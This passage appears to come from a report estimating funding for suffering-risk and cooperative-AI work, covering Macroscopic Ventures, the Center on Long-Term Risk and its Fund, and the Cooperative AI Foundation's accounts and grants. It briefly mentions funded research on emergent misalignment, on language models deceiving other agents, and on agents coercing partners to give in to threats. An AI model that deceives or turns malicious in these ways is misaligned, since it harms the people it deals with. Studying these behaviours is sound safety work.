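The new fund's grants should be easier to count because Lundin plans quarterly reports that break grants down by cause area and include private grants in the totals. The first is due before the end of 2026. The reports will show s-risks and cooperative AI separately from other safety work only if the fund chooses categories that distinguish them.

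## How much does Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures, give?

Macroscopic Ventures set aside about $30 million for 2025 and up to $100 million for 2026. Both sums include grants and investments in companies, and part of the money goes to animal welfare. Apart from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Macroscopic is the funder with the closest ties to suffering risks and cooperative AI, so the share of AI safety funding that goes to these areas depends heavily on how Macroscopic divides its money. Without a complete breakdown, a reasonable guess for 2025 is up to $3 million in the narrow count, $3 million to $10 million in the middle count and $10 million to $20 million in the wide count.

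### From FTX tokens to Anthropic shares

Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded the organisation in Basel in 2019. Althaus had co-written the 2016 essay that gives the usual definition of s-risks. The four were still its only board members two years later, according to the Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021). The organisation is a Swiss association, so it doesn't file the American tax returns in which many foundations list their grants.

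Much of the charity's early money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became the exchange's chief of staff when it launched in 2019. FTX offered early employees its token, FTT, for 5 cents each a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of salary in FTT, about 11.2 million tokens, and had FTX send them to the charity as a grant. This account comes from *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

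At the opening price the tokens were worth $11.2 million, or 20 times the salary Donnelly gave up. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, but its total profit is less clear. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, which retells the same newspaper report, puts it at $150 million, of which $30 million was stuck on the exchange after FTX went bankrupt. CryptoSlate also says the charity sold at $1, which is inconsistent with a $150 million profit. Selling every token at $1 would have raised only $11.2 million, and raising $150 million would have required an average price of more than $13.

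Many charities had to return money they received from FTX, so it matters whose money this was. Donnelly's lawyer told the Wall Street Journal that the tokens replaced unpaid wages and were not FTX's funds. The lawyer also said that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct, according to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from the lawyer's firm, Mintz.

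The charity also invested in Anthropic very early. The EA Forum lists it among the investors in the company's first two large funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million. Jaan Tallinn led the first round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, so the main donors behind three of the five funders all invested in Anthropic at the start.

The size of Macroscopic's stake isn't known, nor is whether it has sold any shares. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that a new funding round had valued it at $965 billion. At that valuation, even a 0.01% stake would be worth $96.5 million, about as much as Macroscopic plans to spend in 2026.

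The only published figures for its assets come from successive versions of an EA Forum entry, which listed about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021, $550 million in September 2021 and $200 million in July 2022. Most of the $550 million was hard to sell quickly, so the charity could not have given away nearly that much at the time. The July 2022 figure predates FTX's collapse by four months, and the frozen $30 million would have been 15% of it.

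Macroscopic's assets have presumably grown a lot since 2022, and the most obvious explanation is the rise in Anthropic's value. If Macroscopic still had only $200 million, spending $100 million in 2026 would use up half, and it expects to spend significantly more in the years ahead.

### What the annual totals include

The only figure for 2024 is about $10 million in grants. It deserves little weight because it comes from Granted AI, a commercial grant-search service that gives no source. If the figure is roughly right, Macroscopic's budget tripled in 2025 and will more than triple again in 2026 if it spends the full amount.

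The 2025 figure is better supported, but the sources disagree about what it covers. The EA Forum describes it as around $30 million in grants, while Macroscopic Ventures' job advertisement *Operations Manager* says the organisation had allocated $30 million to "combined grantmaking and impact investing". Impact investing means buying stakes in companies whose work the investor thinks will do good. The funder's own description is safer, and it implies that grants came to less than $30 million unless Macroscopic made no investments that year. "Allocated" also refers to a budget, so the amount paid out could be different.

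The plan for 2026 has the same ambiguity. On its grants page, which Manifund quotes, Macroscopic plans to "give up to $100m in total" to organisations and individuals. In a 2026 job post, however, it says it is putting up to $100 million into grants and investments, covering animal welfare and wider social risks as well as AI. Both figures are upper limits, so actual spending could be much lower.

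Manifund enters the full $30 million and $100 million in its table of AI safety funding, even though the table is supposed to leave out other causes. Removing half of Macroscopic's money would lower the field's 2025 total of $566 million by less than 3%. The total for s-risks and cooperative AI depends much more on how much of Macroscopic's money is counted, because Macroscopic may supply most of that funding.

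### The known grants

Trace draws partly on Macroscopic's own grant list. That list seems to be incomplete or to leave some grants undated, because Manifund leaves the number of Macroscopic's 2025 grants blank in its Bulletin. The table below comes from reference pages and announcements by recipients and partners, not from Macroscopic's own site, so it certainly misses some grants.

| Date | Recipient or programme | Amount | Smallest count that includes it |
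|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15,000,000 | Middle |
| September 2021 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon University | $3,000,000 | Middle |
| May 2024 | New York University's programme on mind, ethics and policy | $1,000,000 | Wide |
| Unknown | CLR | Unknown | Narrow |
| Unknown | Eleos AI | Unknown | Wide |
| Unknown | Digital sentience grants with Longview and The Navigation Fund | Unknown | Wide |
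| Unknown | Rethink Priorities | Unknown | Wide, if for AI welfare |
| Unknown | Institute for Law and AI | Unknown | None, by subject |
| Unknown | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Unknown | None, by subject |
| 2026 | Call for proposals on middle powers, with the Astralis Foundation | Part of about $10 million | None |

The $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, in the first row, is by far the largest known promise. The funder announced it in *Commitment to fund the cooperative AI foundation* (2021) under its original name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The promise equalled a third of the funder's assets a few months earlier, but only about 4% of its assets at the end of the month in which it made the promise. The $3 million for Carnegie Mellon helped set up a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer, one of the researchers behind the *CoopEval* tests of cooperation between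 AI agents.

The New York University gift went into an endowment, a fund that an institution invests so that the returns can pay for its work indefinitely. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program reports that The Navigation Fund gave another $5 million. Macroscopic's $1 million counts as 2024 giving, but it may pay for research in 2026 without appearing in any 2026 grant list. The programme also studies animal minds, so a strict count of AI welfare funding would include only part of the gift.

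Cooperative AI accounts for $18 million (95%) of the $19 million in the table that has both an amount and a clear recipient. That share is not a reliable guide to Macroscopic's usual split, because both cooperative AI pledges date from 2021 and helped to launch new institutions, which tend to announce their founding gifts. A routine renewal for a policy group attracts much less attention. Granted AI is the only source for the grants to Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and it lists no amount for either.

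The table gives no amounts for 2025 grants, so these records are compatible with almost any division of the $30 million. Manifund says Macroscopic's grants range from $100,000 to $15 million each, and one grant at the top of that range would have used half of the 2025 budget. Public application rounds might have helped outsiders work out what Macroscopic funded, but it does not usually choose grantees that way.

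The middle powers call is the best-documented item for 2026. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for instance by using their place in the chip supply chain or checking that others keep to agreements. The expected total is about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, but the call doesn't show how much Macroscopic is contributing. One topic is helping the great powers coordinate. The middle count excludes this, as it does the Oxford China Policy Lab's work, because it is cooperation between governments. Applications closed on 23 October 2026 and decisions can take eight weeks, so some of the money may not reach recipients until 2027.

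### How Macroscopic describes its aims

Macroscopic's descriptions of its work have become more concrete since 2019, but they rarely mention suffering. Its legal purpose, which OnlineInfo (2026) reproduces from the Swiss commercial register, is to improve the quality of life of future generations as fully as possible, chiefly by helping to avoid risks from technology. The text lists relevant fields, including AI, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict research, and also permits work to protect animals and reduce their suffering. The EA Forum still described the organisation in much the same way at the end of 2023.

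The combination of game theory and conflict research is a hint of a more specific purpose than general concern for the long-term future, though a reader could easily miss it. CLR uses those fields to study how AI systems might carry out threats against each other.

When New York University's new centre opened in 2024, the student newspaper Washington Square News (2024) quoted the funder's aim as building "compassion for all sentient beings". Macroscopic Ventures was more direct in the 2025 job advertisement, which asked applicants to share its values of "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Suffering-focused ethics gives special priority to preventing suffering, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. Together, these views come close to the philosophical case for working on s-risks.

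As of April 2026, the EA Forum's entry on the funder, which refers readers to Macroscopic's 2025 text on its focus areas, listed three aims: reducing existential risks from conflict, reducing "catastrophic AI misuse by malevolent or fanatical actors", and improving AI welfare. It gives cooperative AI as its example of how to prevent conflict, and information security and compute governance (monitoring or restricting the chips needed for advanced AI) as its examples for misuse. The interest in malevolent actors goes back at least to a 2020 essay by Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who also worked on surrogate goals.

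Macroscopic Ventures divides its 2026 work differently, into AI, "societal long-term risks" and animal welfare. Within AI, it lists governance and policy first, then welfare, then cooperative AI. It puts fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors under societal risks, so some of that work may have little to do with AI. Manifund also lists "reason & democracy", which presumably covers the quality of public reasoning.

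None of these descriptions uses the term "s-risk", so anyone searching for that term would miss this funder, even though its staff are supposed to share suffering-focused values.

The staff list is another clue to Macroscopic's priorities. Manifund counted 17 people in November 2026. AI governance, with one grants director, was the only named AI programme, and one of the three grants associates worked on animal welfare. Governance may therefore now receive more attention than cooperative AI, but this is weak evidence about money because one person can recommend a $15 million grant.

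### A tenth, a third or all of it

Without a breakdown, one can at least see what different fractions would mean.

| Fraction that falls in a given count | 2025 ($30 million) | 2026 (if Macroscopic spends $100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $3 million | $10 million |
| A third | $10 million | $33.3 million |
| All | $30 million | $100 million |

A tenth is probably the most to assume for the narrow count. Macroscopic says its values are suffering-focused, but a funder with such values can also give money for other reasons, such as helping farmed animals. The argument for including everything is that the count includes grants based on motive.

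CLR is the only known recipient that clearly belongs in the narrow count. If Macroscopic gave CLR anything in 2025, it probably gave at least $100,000, the smallest grant it usually makes. A tenth of the budget would be $3 million, 15 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for CLR that year. Macroscopic could have given that much to s-risk organisations, but the known grants don't suggest that it did.

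The two promises from 2021 are the best guide to the middle count. If Macroscopic paid the $18 million in equal yearly parts from 2021 to 2025, $3.6 million would fall in 2025, or 12% of the budget. Reaching a third of the budget, or $10 million, would take another $6.4 million for cooperative AI or s-risks. If Macroscopic paid the $18 million sooner, or if one counts grants by the date of the promise, none of it belongs in 2025 and the whole $10 million would have to come from newer grants. The payment schedule isn't public, so a tenth to a third is a fair range, though the true figure could be lower.

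The wide count could include much more, because it covers conflict between AI systems, misuse by malevolent actors and AI welfare. It can't include everything, because Macroscopic also funds animal welfare. If Macroscopic divided its money the same way as its three grants associates, $10 million would go to animals and $20 million would remain. This is a crude estimate, but $20 million is a more sensible upper limit than $30 million.

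How much of the $20 million counts depends mostly on whether AI governance grants are classified by motive or by subject. Macroscopic may pay for research on controlling AI chips because it wants to keep the chips away from fanatics. Such a grant belongs in the wide count by motive, but by subject it is ordinary AI governance and belongs in none of the three counts. If governance made up half of the $20 million, the wide count would be $20 million by motive and $10 million by subject.

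All of these figures would be lower if much of the budget went to investments. If a third of the $30 million went into companies and the rest were divided in the same way, the middle count would fall to between $2 million and $6.7 million, and the wide count to between $6.7 million and $13.3 million.

If Macroscopic spends its full $100 million in 2026, the original fractions give up to $10 million for the narrow count, $10 million to $33 million for the middle count and $33 million to $67 million for the wide count. If it spends $60 million, the middle count is $6 million to $20 million. The middle powers call narrows the range only slightly. If Macroscopic is paying half of the expected $10 million, 5% of its maximum budget lies outside all three counts. A new promise as large as the one to the Cooperative AI Foundation would have a bigger effect, adding 15 percentage points to the middle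 count's share of that budget.

Even the low guesses are large compared with what the other funders give. A tenth of Macroscopic's 2025 funding is nearly three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year in total to all the groups that could reasonably be included in the middle count. Each further tenth would add about half a percentage point to the share of all philanthropic AI safety money that goes to suffering risks and cooperative AI.

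## What do the suffering-risk organisations receive and spend?

Two active organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering, say they aim to reduce suffering risks. Their combined 2025 budget was roughly $2 million, more than nine-tenths of it CLR's. Grants with a published amount cover only about a tenth of the income CLR expected that year, so funders' grant lists leave out most of the money for this work.

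The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) keeps its accounts in pounds. The conversions below use $1.26 per pound, the rate implied by its *Budget* for 2024, published in both currencies.

### CLR's accounts

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has filed audited accounts since it became a British charity in 2021. The first set, *Annual report and financial statements* (2022), covers 18 months, but most of the activity falls in 2022 because CLR only became independent at the end of 2021. Later figures come from *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), the 2024 edition and CLR's *2025 Budget*. The table separates CLR's own money from the CLR Fund, which makes grants only to other people and organisations.

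| Period | CLR's own income | CLR's own spending | Gifts to the CLR Fund | Grants CLR paid from the Fund | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.26m | £1.72m | £119,000 | £0 | 9 |
| 2023 | £3.00m | £1.98m | £41,000 | £32,000 | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.17m | £2.22m | £137,000 | £137,000 | 17 |
| 2025 (budget) | £1.97m | £1.50m | Not included | Not included | No figure |

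The last row shows planned figures. According to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page, CLR filed its 2024 accounts on 31 October 2025, ten months after the year ended, so its 2025 accounts should appear around the end of 2026.

A single grant can distort a year's income, so the apparent steady fall may be misleading. CLR counts a grant as income as soon as it is entitled to the money, even if it will spend it later. For 2023 it budgeted for £1.9 million and received £3.0 million. A grant of about £1.05 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year accounts for nearly all of the difference.

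The planned fall in spending is also misleading, because it comes from office costs rather than research. In 2024 CLR spent £602,000 on rent and maintenance and set aside £115,000 for repairs it owed on premises it was leaving. It also wrote off £282,000 of equipment and building work, nearly all of it in the same premises. Together these came to about £1 million, or 42% of CLR's spending, compared with 36% for staff. For 2025 CLR budgeted £153,000 for the office and £880,000 for staff, whose budget is slightly more than it paid them in 2024.

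The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent a lot on rent in 2024, so its total spending overstates how much went to s-risk research. CLR also hired less than it expected to. Its employee costs for the year were £857,000, compared with the £1.26 million it had projected in its middle scenario.

Mia Taylor became CLR's research director after Clifton left in January 2025, but she also left that August. The summer research fellowship took four people in 2025, down from ten in 2024. CLR says it chose a smaller group to keep the quality of mentorship high.

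The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has enough money by its own standards. At the end of 2024 it held £2.52 million of its own, excluding the Fund. If 2025 went to plan, it began 2026 with about £3.0 million, enough for two years at its 2025 rate of spending. It could then cover 2026 with no new income and still have the 12 months of reserves it aims for. In December 2025 CLR asked donors for $400,000, mostly to hire three to five people and pay for computing. On these figures the appeal was meant to fund growth, although low income in 2025 would change that conclusion.

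### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), is much smaller. It publishes books and essays on suffering-focused ethics and s-risks, and runs an introductory fellowship. Its yearly budget has been around $125,000. It expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 because it had grown from three people to seven, many of them part-time, equivalent to about five full-time staff. It had $75,000 in reserve and estimated its funding gap at $150,000 or more.

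A reader of that appeal asked how seven people could live on such a budget, when some organisations would pay that much to one person. A co-founder replied that many staff were part-time, pay was moderate, and he didn't need a regular salary himself. The Center for Reducing Suffering's 2026 budget works out at about $40,000 per full-time post. CLR's total spending in 2024 was about $175,000 per member of staff, though office costs inflate that figure. Spending is a poor guide to how many people work on s-risks. CLR spent more than 20 times as much as the Center in 2024, but had only three or four times as many staff as the Center has now.

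The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that individual donors supply all of the organisation's funding. If so, it receives no grants from Coefficient Giving or other institutional funders, and any count based on their databases will put its funding at zero.

The two charities are linked through Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, sits on CLR's board and helps choose the CLR Fund's grants.

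A third organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, used to be CLR's parent and kept collecting donations for CLR after the two separated. It began winding up in 2024 and passed its remaining donations for CLR's work to CLR, so some of CLR's income that year was money donors had given earlier. Macroscopic Ventures shares much of this outlook, but it is a funder with wider aims. Smaller groups may well exist, and general charities sometimes employ a person or two on the subject, but neither would change the total much because CLR accounts for most of it.

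### The CLR Fund's 46 grants

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 46 grants from the CLR Fund since 2018, worth about $1.63 million. Most of the older entries are in dollars. The table converts the later ones at $1.26 per pound, except for one grant of €2,500, which it converts at $1.08 per euro. A rate of $1.36 per pound would raise the total by 1%. The table lists each instalment of a grant under the year it was paid.

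| Year | New grants | Paid that year | Largest new grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 | $27,000 |
| 2019 | 6 | $217,000 | $82,000 |
| 2020 | 5 | $286,000 | $145,000 |
| 2021 | 7 | $549,000 | $251,000 |
| 2022 | 8 | $252,000 | $85,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | $99,000 | $39,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $170,000 | $49,000 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 2026 so far | 2 | $6,500 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **46** | **$1.63 million** | |

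The 2021 peak came largely from two awards, $251,060 for Michael Wellman's bargaining research at Michigan and $100,000 for Caspar Oesterheld's doctoral studies. Without them, the Fund would have paid out about $198,000 that year, less than in 2019. No grant since has reached $100,000. The only grant listed for 2025 is the $1,300 for research on emergent misalignment, in which an AI model turns broadly malicious after narrow training. In 2026 the Fund has paid $5,000 to model the conditions for particular harmful scenarios and £1,200 for research on how advanced AI agents might influence one another without communicating.

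The Fund had £127,507 at the end of 2024, and the three grants since then add up to about 5% of that, so lack of money doesn't explain the drop. CLR doesn't give a reason. The Fund may be getting fewer good applications. Many past grantees came through CLR's fellowships and career advice, and CLR cut back its community building in late 2024 as staff left. The managers may also have less time or be more selective than before.

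It is also possible that the list is incomplete. For 2023 there are three different counts:

| Source | Grants in 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Current list | 5 | $99,000 |
| Audited accounts | 7 | $120,000 |
| Earlier version of the Fund's page | 8 | $132,500 |

The earlier version of the list, for which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) promised details later, may have included grants that the managers had approved but not yet paid. The difference between the list and the accounts is harder to explain, because the accounts cover money that CLR or the Effective Altruism Foundation had actually granted. For 2024 the two totals agree to within about 3%, though the list and the accounts show different numbers of grants. The list is therefore quite possibly missing a grant or two for 2025. Even if the 2025 gap were as large as the biggest one for 2023, the Fund would have given only about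 $35,000 in 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2023 set aside £150,000 ($189,000) for the Fund's grants, the same amount as for 2022. The Fund's grants exceeded that amount in 2022 but have not reached it since.

### What the Fund pays for

By motive all 46 grants are s-risk funding, but by subject they are a mixture.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, conflict and bargaining between agents | 13 | $851,000 | 52% |
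| General study costs and career support | 12 | $358,000 | 22% |
| Wild animals and the spread of life in space | 5 | $130,000 | 8% |
| Decision theory and related mathematics | 4 | $106,000 | 7% |
| How AI models learn and behave | 3 | $24,000 | 1% |
| Other research | 9 | $165,000 | 10% |

The first row includes scholarships for people whose degrees clearly concerned interactions between agents, such as Oesterheld's. Moving his and two similar scholarships to the second row would cut the first to 32% and raise the second to 42%. Only two of the 46 entries mention s-risks in their stated purpose, and they account for about $44,000, or 3% of the money. A keyword search for s-risks would therefore miss nearly all of this fund's grant money, even though it is the most s-risk-focused fund.

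The Fund has sometimes made grants outside its main concern, including some for work on wild animals. In 2019 it gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative for research on wild-animal welfare from a long-term perspective. The managers wrote that they didn't believe such research contributed to their main priorities, but that it might make people care more about preventing suffering. They approved the grant partly because the Fund had a lot of money at the time. Wild-animal welfare is relevant to s-risks because space settlers might spread wild-animal suffering.

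Decision theory is relevant to the Fund's main focus. The largest grant in the decision theory row, £66,000, freed the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed from teaching for a year to work on evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Two AI systems that reason in similar ways might each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, and so cooperate without any contact. The managers hoped such research would eventually help competing AI systems cooperate more, but were unsure whether it would ever apply to AI safety.

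The study and career grants support people who might later contribute to work on s-risks. One grant paid $85,144 for a master's degree in computer science designed for graduates of other subjects. Another paid $7,000 for a consultant to help a student transfer to a better university. Such grants can lead to research in the field. The Fund supported Anthony DiGiovanni's doctorate in statistics in 2020 and 2021, and he went on to do research at CLR. Niels Warncke received £3,200 in 2024 and now leads CLR's empirical research. The managers expected at least two grantees, Johannes Treutlein and Jaime Sevilla, never to make s-risks their main subject, but thought they might contribute occasionally.

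The Fund is now smaller and mostly pays for degrees. Since the start of 2024, 82% of its money has gone towards students' tuition and living costs, including for a PhD on attitudes to animals and digital minds and another on multi-agent safety. This is a reasonable way to build a small field, but it pays for little s-risk research in the year the money is paid out.

Someone sorting grants by subject would probably file the emergent misalignment grant under alignment, because many people with no interest in s-risks also want this research. CLR collaborated on the original emergent misalignment paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since done follow-up work. Emergent misalignment worries CLR in particular because an AI with a malicious character might cause suffering on purpose, whereas most misaligned systems would be indifferent to it.

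The Fund's $1.63 million could be classified as s-risk funding, as mostly cooperative AI funding, or as mainly scholarship funding with some for research. The choice hardly matters for 2025, when there is only $1,300 to classify.

### Income with no public record

Several funders have given to CLR, but only a few of their grants have public amounts. The table compares those grants with CLR's total income, including gifts to the CLR Fund up to 2024.

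| Period | CLR's income | Grants with a public amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | $4.25 million | $1,218,000 | 29% |
| 2023 | $3.83 million | $1,327,000 | 35% |
| 2024 | $2.91 million | None | 0% |
| **July 2021 to 2024** | **$11.0 million** | **$2,545,000** | **23%** |
| 2025 (budget) | $2.49 million | About $247,000 | 10% |

The grants up to 2024 all came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 2025 figure combines that fund's $200,000 with half of the Cooperative AI Foundation's £74,344 grant for 2025 to 2026. It may be slightly too high, because Taylor held the foundation's grant and CLR may not have kept all of it when she left. The Foresight Institute also funded the same research on spite, but the amount isn't public.

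About $8.5 million of CLR's income up to 2024 therefore has no matching public grant. When CLR took over from the Effective Altruism Foundation, it presumably inherited donations from before July 2021, perhaps including part of Open Philanthropy's $1 million from 2019. The foundation's closing transfer in 2024 also included some donations from before July 2021. Neither is likely to cover the $8.5 million, though the accounts don't show how much CLR received from the foundation.

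Small donors can't explain it either. CLR's accounts list donations separately from grants, and donations were only £8,904 in 2023 and £172,252 in 2024. Almost all the rest of its income was grants from institutions, though an institution can pass on a private person's money, as the Effective Altruism Foundation did for years.

The best clue to who funds CLR is the note in its accounts on related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity's leadership. CLR received £2.73 million from them up to the end of 2022, £1.63 million in 2023 and £0.47 million in 2024, a total of £4.83 million, or 55% of its income for the whole period. The accounts don't name them, but Macroscopic Ventures and the Effective Altruism Foundation are the obvious candidates. CLR describes itself as affiliated with Macroscopic, and three of Macroscopic's four founders have sat on CLR's board,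 including Ruairí Donnelly, who chaired it until July 2023.

His departure may be why the related-party figure fell sharply in 2024. If Macroscopic stopped counting as a related party, its grants would appear elsewhere in the accounts, even if they were as large as before. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that Macroscopic gave less.

If related parties supplied 55% of CLR's income and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 23%, other donors supplied the remaining 22%. But if some of the Fund's money reached CLR through the Effective Altruism Foundation, it is counted in both shares, and 22% is too low. If all of it did, other donors supplied 45%. Some of the foundation's transfers also came from private donors, which raises the other donors' share, but some of the 2024 remainder may have come from Macroscopic, which would lower it.

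Between a quarter and a half of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) income probably comes from donors who appear in no public grant database. For 2025, that would be $0.6 million to $1.2 million of the $2.5 million CLR expected. One of these donors is Community Foundation Ireland, which CLR lists as an institutional funder and which may be passing on someone else's money. The others are individuals and foundations that CLR doesn't name.

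The accounts also lower the upper estimate of Macroscopic's 2025 giving to s-risk organisations from $3 million, a tenth of its budget, to about $2.2 million. CLR expected only about that much in 2025 on top of the grants whose amounts are public, and the Center for Reducing Suffering takes no institutional money. Macroscopic could therefore have given more only if CLR raised much more than it planned. If private donors gave as much as estimated above, Macroscopic gave roughly $1.0 million to $1.6 million.

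For the narrow count, CLR's own income is a better starting point than the funders' lists, as long as grants to CLR aren't then counted again. On that basis, the 2025 total is about $2.5 million, or $2.6 million with the Center for Reducing Suffering's usual budget. Counting spending instead gives $2.0 million, because CLR planned to save almost a quarter of what it received.

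## How much money does cooperative AI research receive?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main charity that funds this field, received about $3 million in 2024 and probably a similar amount in 2025. Nearly all of it came from Macroscopic Ventures. In 2026 the foundation joined an AI company, a government agency and other backers in offering up to $10 million for research on groups of AI agents. The total can depend far more on how one counts that offer, and on how much ordinary academic research on multi-agent systems one includes, than on any of the foundation's own grants.

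### The foundation's accounts

The latest figures come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), and the earlier ones from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). Dollar figures again use $1.26 per pound.

| Period | Income | Spending | Grants (part of spending) | Reserves at the end |
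|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2.42m | £0.09m | £0.01m | £2.46m |
| 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m | £1.81m | £2.08m |
| 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m | £1.03m | £2.72m |
| **Total** | **£6.76m** | **£4.17m** | **£2.85m** | |

The first row covers only six months. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* gives only the period's end date, so it is easy to mistake the £2.42 million for a full year's income. At the end of December, the foundation was still waiting for nearly all of that money.

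The register lists only grants to institutions, so it omits the £278,142 that the foundation gave to PhD students in 2024, which was more than a quarter of its grants that year. The register ends with 2024, so the figures for 2025 have to be estimated.

All the income in the table came from grants, except about £30,000 that came mostly from events. Macroscopic supplied all of the 2023 grant income, and the 2024 grant income matches a $3.0 million payment from the same funder.

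Grants fell from 77% of the foundation's spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024. Staff costs more than doubled to £382,000, and events cost another £250,000. The events included a summer school for 46 people, most of them current or prospective PhD students, and a retreat for senior researchers.

### How much of the $15 million has it spent?

The foundation spent about $5.3 million between July 2022 and the end of 2024, or 35% of the $15 million that Macroscopic promised in 2021. This includes some grants it hadn't yet paid, because it normally records a grant as spending when it makes the offer. It owed £1.29 million at the end of 2024, probably mostly for such grants. Subtracting that debt leaves about $3.6 million paid out, roughly a quarter of the promise. Neither figure includes the foundation's first year, from July 2021 to June 2022.

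Macroscopic pays in yearly instalments. The accounts show a four-year commitment of $11.4 million (£8.95 million) but not which years it covers. The 2023 and 2024 payments made up about $5.5 million of it. If the commitment runs from 2023 to 2026, about $3 million a year remained for 2025 and 2026. If it began with the 2022 payment, about $2.9 million remained for 2025 and nothing for 2026.

The first reading fits the original promise better. The 2022 payment was worth about $3.1 million, and adding the $11.4 million gives $14.5 million. That would leave about $0.5 million for the foundation's first year, which is plausible for a new charity making its first grants.

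On either reading, the foundation received about $3 million in 2025. That is a tenth of Macroscopic's budget for the year, so this recipient's accounts give some support to the lower end of the middle-count estimate for Macroscopic.

If the first reading is right, the money promised in 2021 runs out at the end of 2026, apart from whatever the Cooperative AI Foundation has saved. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation sought someone to shape its direction over the next five years. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) quotes the foundation's chair, Gillian Hadfield, as saying that this is the moment to "accelerate and scale its efforts". Expanding would take a new commitment from Macroscopic or another funder.

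### Three grants from 350 applications

A lack of money doesn't seem to have limited the foundation so far. Its reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research in 2024 if it found enough good proposals. Its four application rounds drew just over 350 proposals, but it funded only three, for £657,000 in total, and asked two more applicants for revisions.

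One explanation is that few people can yet do good research on cooperative AI. The foundation may also have described what it wanted too loosely, since it responded by making its guidelines more specific and asking only the best applicants for a full proposal. The PhD fellowship partly contradicts the first explanation, because the foundation judged 30% of the 150 first-round applications, about 45, relevant and high-quality. It offered fellowships to 16 people and gave full funding to eight.

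The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for the next cohort and 14 fellows. The best-funded fellows, called scholars, get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which suggests there are two or three of them. This funding would then total at most $360,000 over three years, about as much as one large university grant.

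The Cooperative AI Foundation had published the amounts of 17 research grants by July 2025. They add up to about $3.7 million (at $1.08 per euro and ten Swedish kronor per dollar), with a median of about $186,000. It had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet described. Tilli (2025) says in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the funded projects are unfinished, so it is too early to judge their long-term impact.

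### What the grants pay for

The table leaves out the Michigan, Stanford, Uppsala, humanitarian negotiation and spite projects, which came up earlier as examples of how to classify grants.

| Recipient | Amount | What the project studies |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Game theory and decision theory for AI agents that need to cooperate |
| University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | How well language models negotiate, deceive and understand other agents |
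| University of Washington | $293,574 | How self-interested AI agents develop norms for sharing a resource |
| Harvard | $233,264 | How one AI system can serve a group of people who disagree |
| University of Oxford | £166,370 | Machine learning among several agents that are all learning |
| University of Bonn | €172,000 | When large groups of agents learn to cooperate without being designed to |
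| New York University | $150,974 | How an agent can adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners |
| Harvard | $140,000 | How one agent's commitment can lead others to cooperate |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Dangers to international peace from interactions between AI agents |
| University College London | £10,000 | How an agent can influence what other agents learn |

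The Carnegie Mellon grant also pays for workshops, online seminars and visiting researchers, so not all of the $500,000 goes directly to research.

The smallest grant illustrates the field well. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times and learn as they go. If each treats the other's behaviour as fixed, both may learn to defect, because defecting scores higher in any single round. An agent that uses "opponent shaping" takes into account that its partner is learning too. It can reward cooperation until the partner learns to cooperate, which leaves both better off. The same skill could presumably teach a partner to give in to threats.

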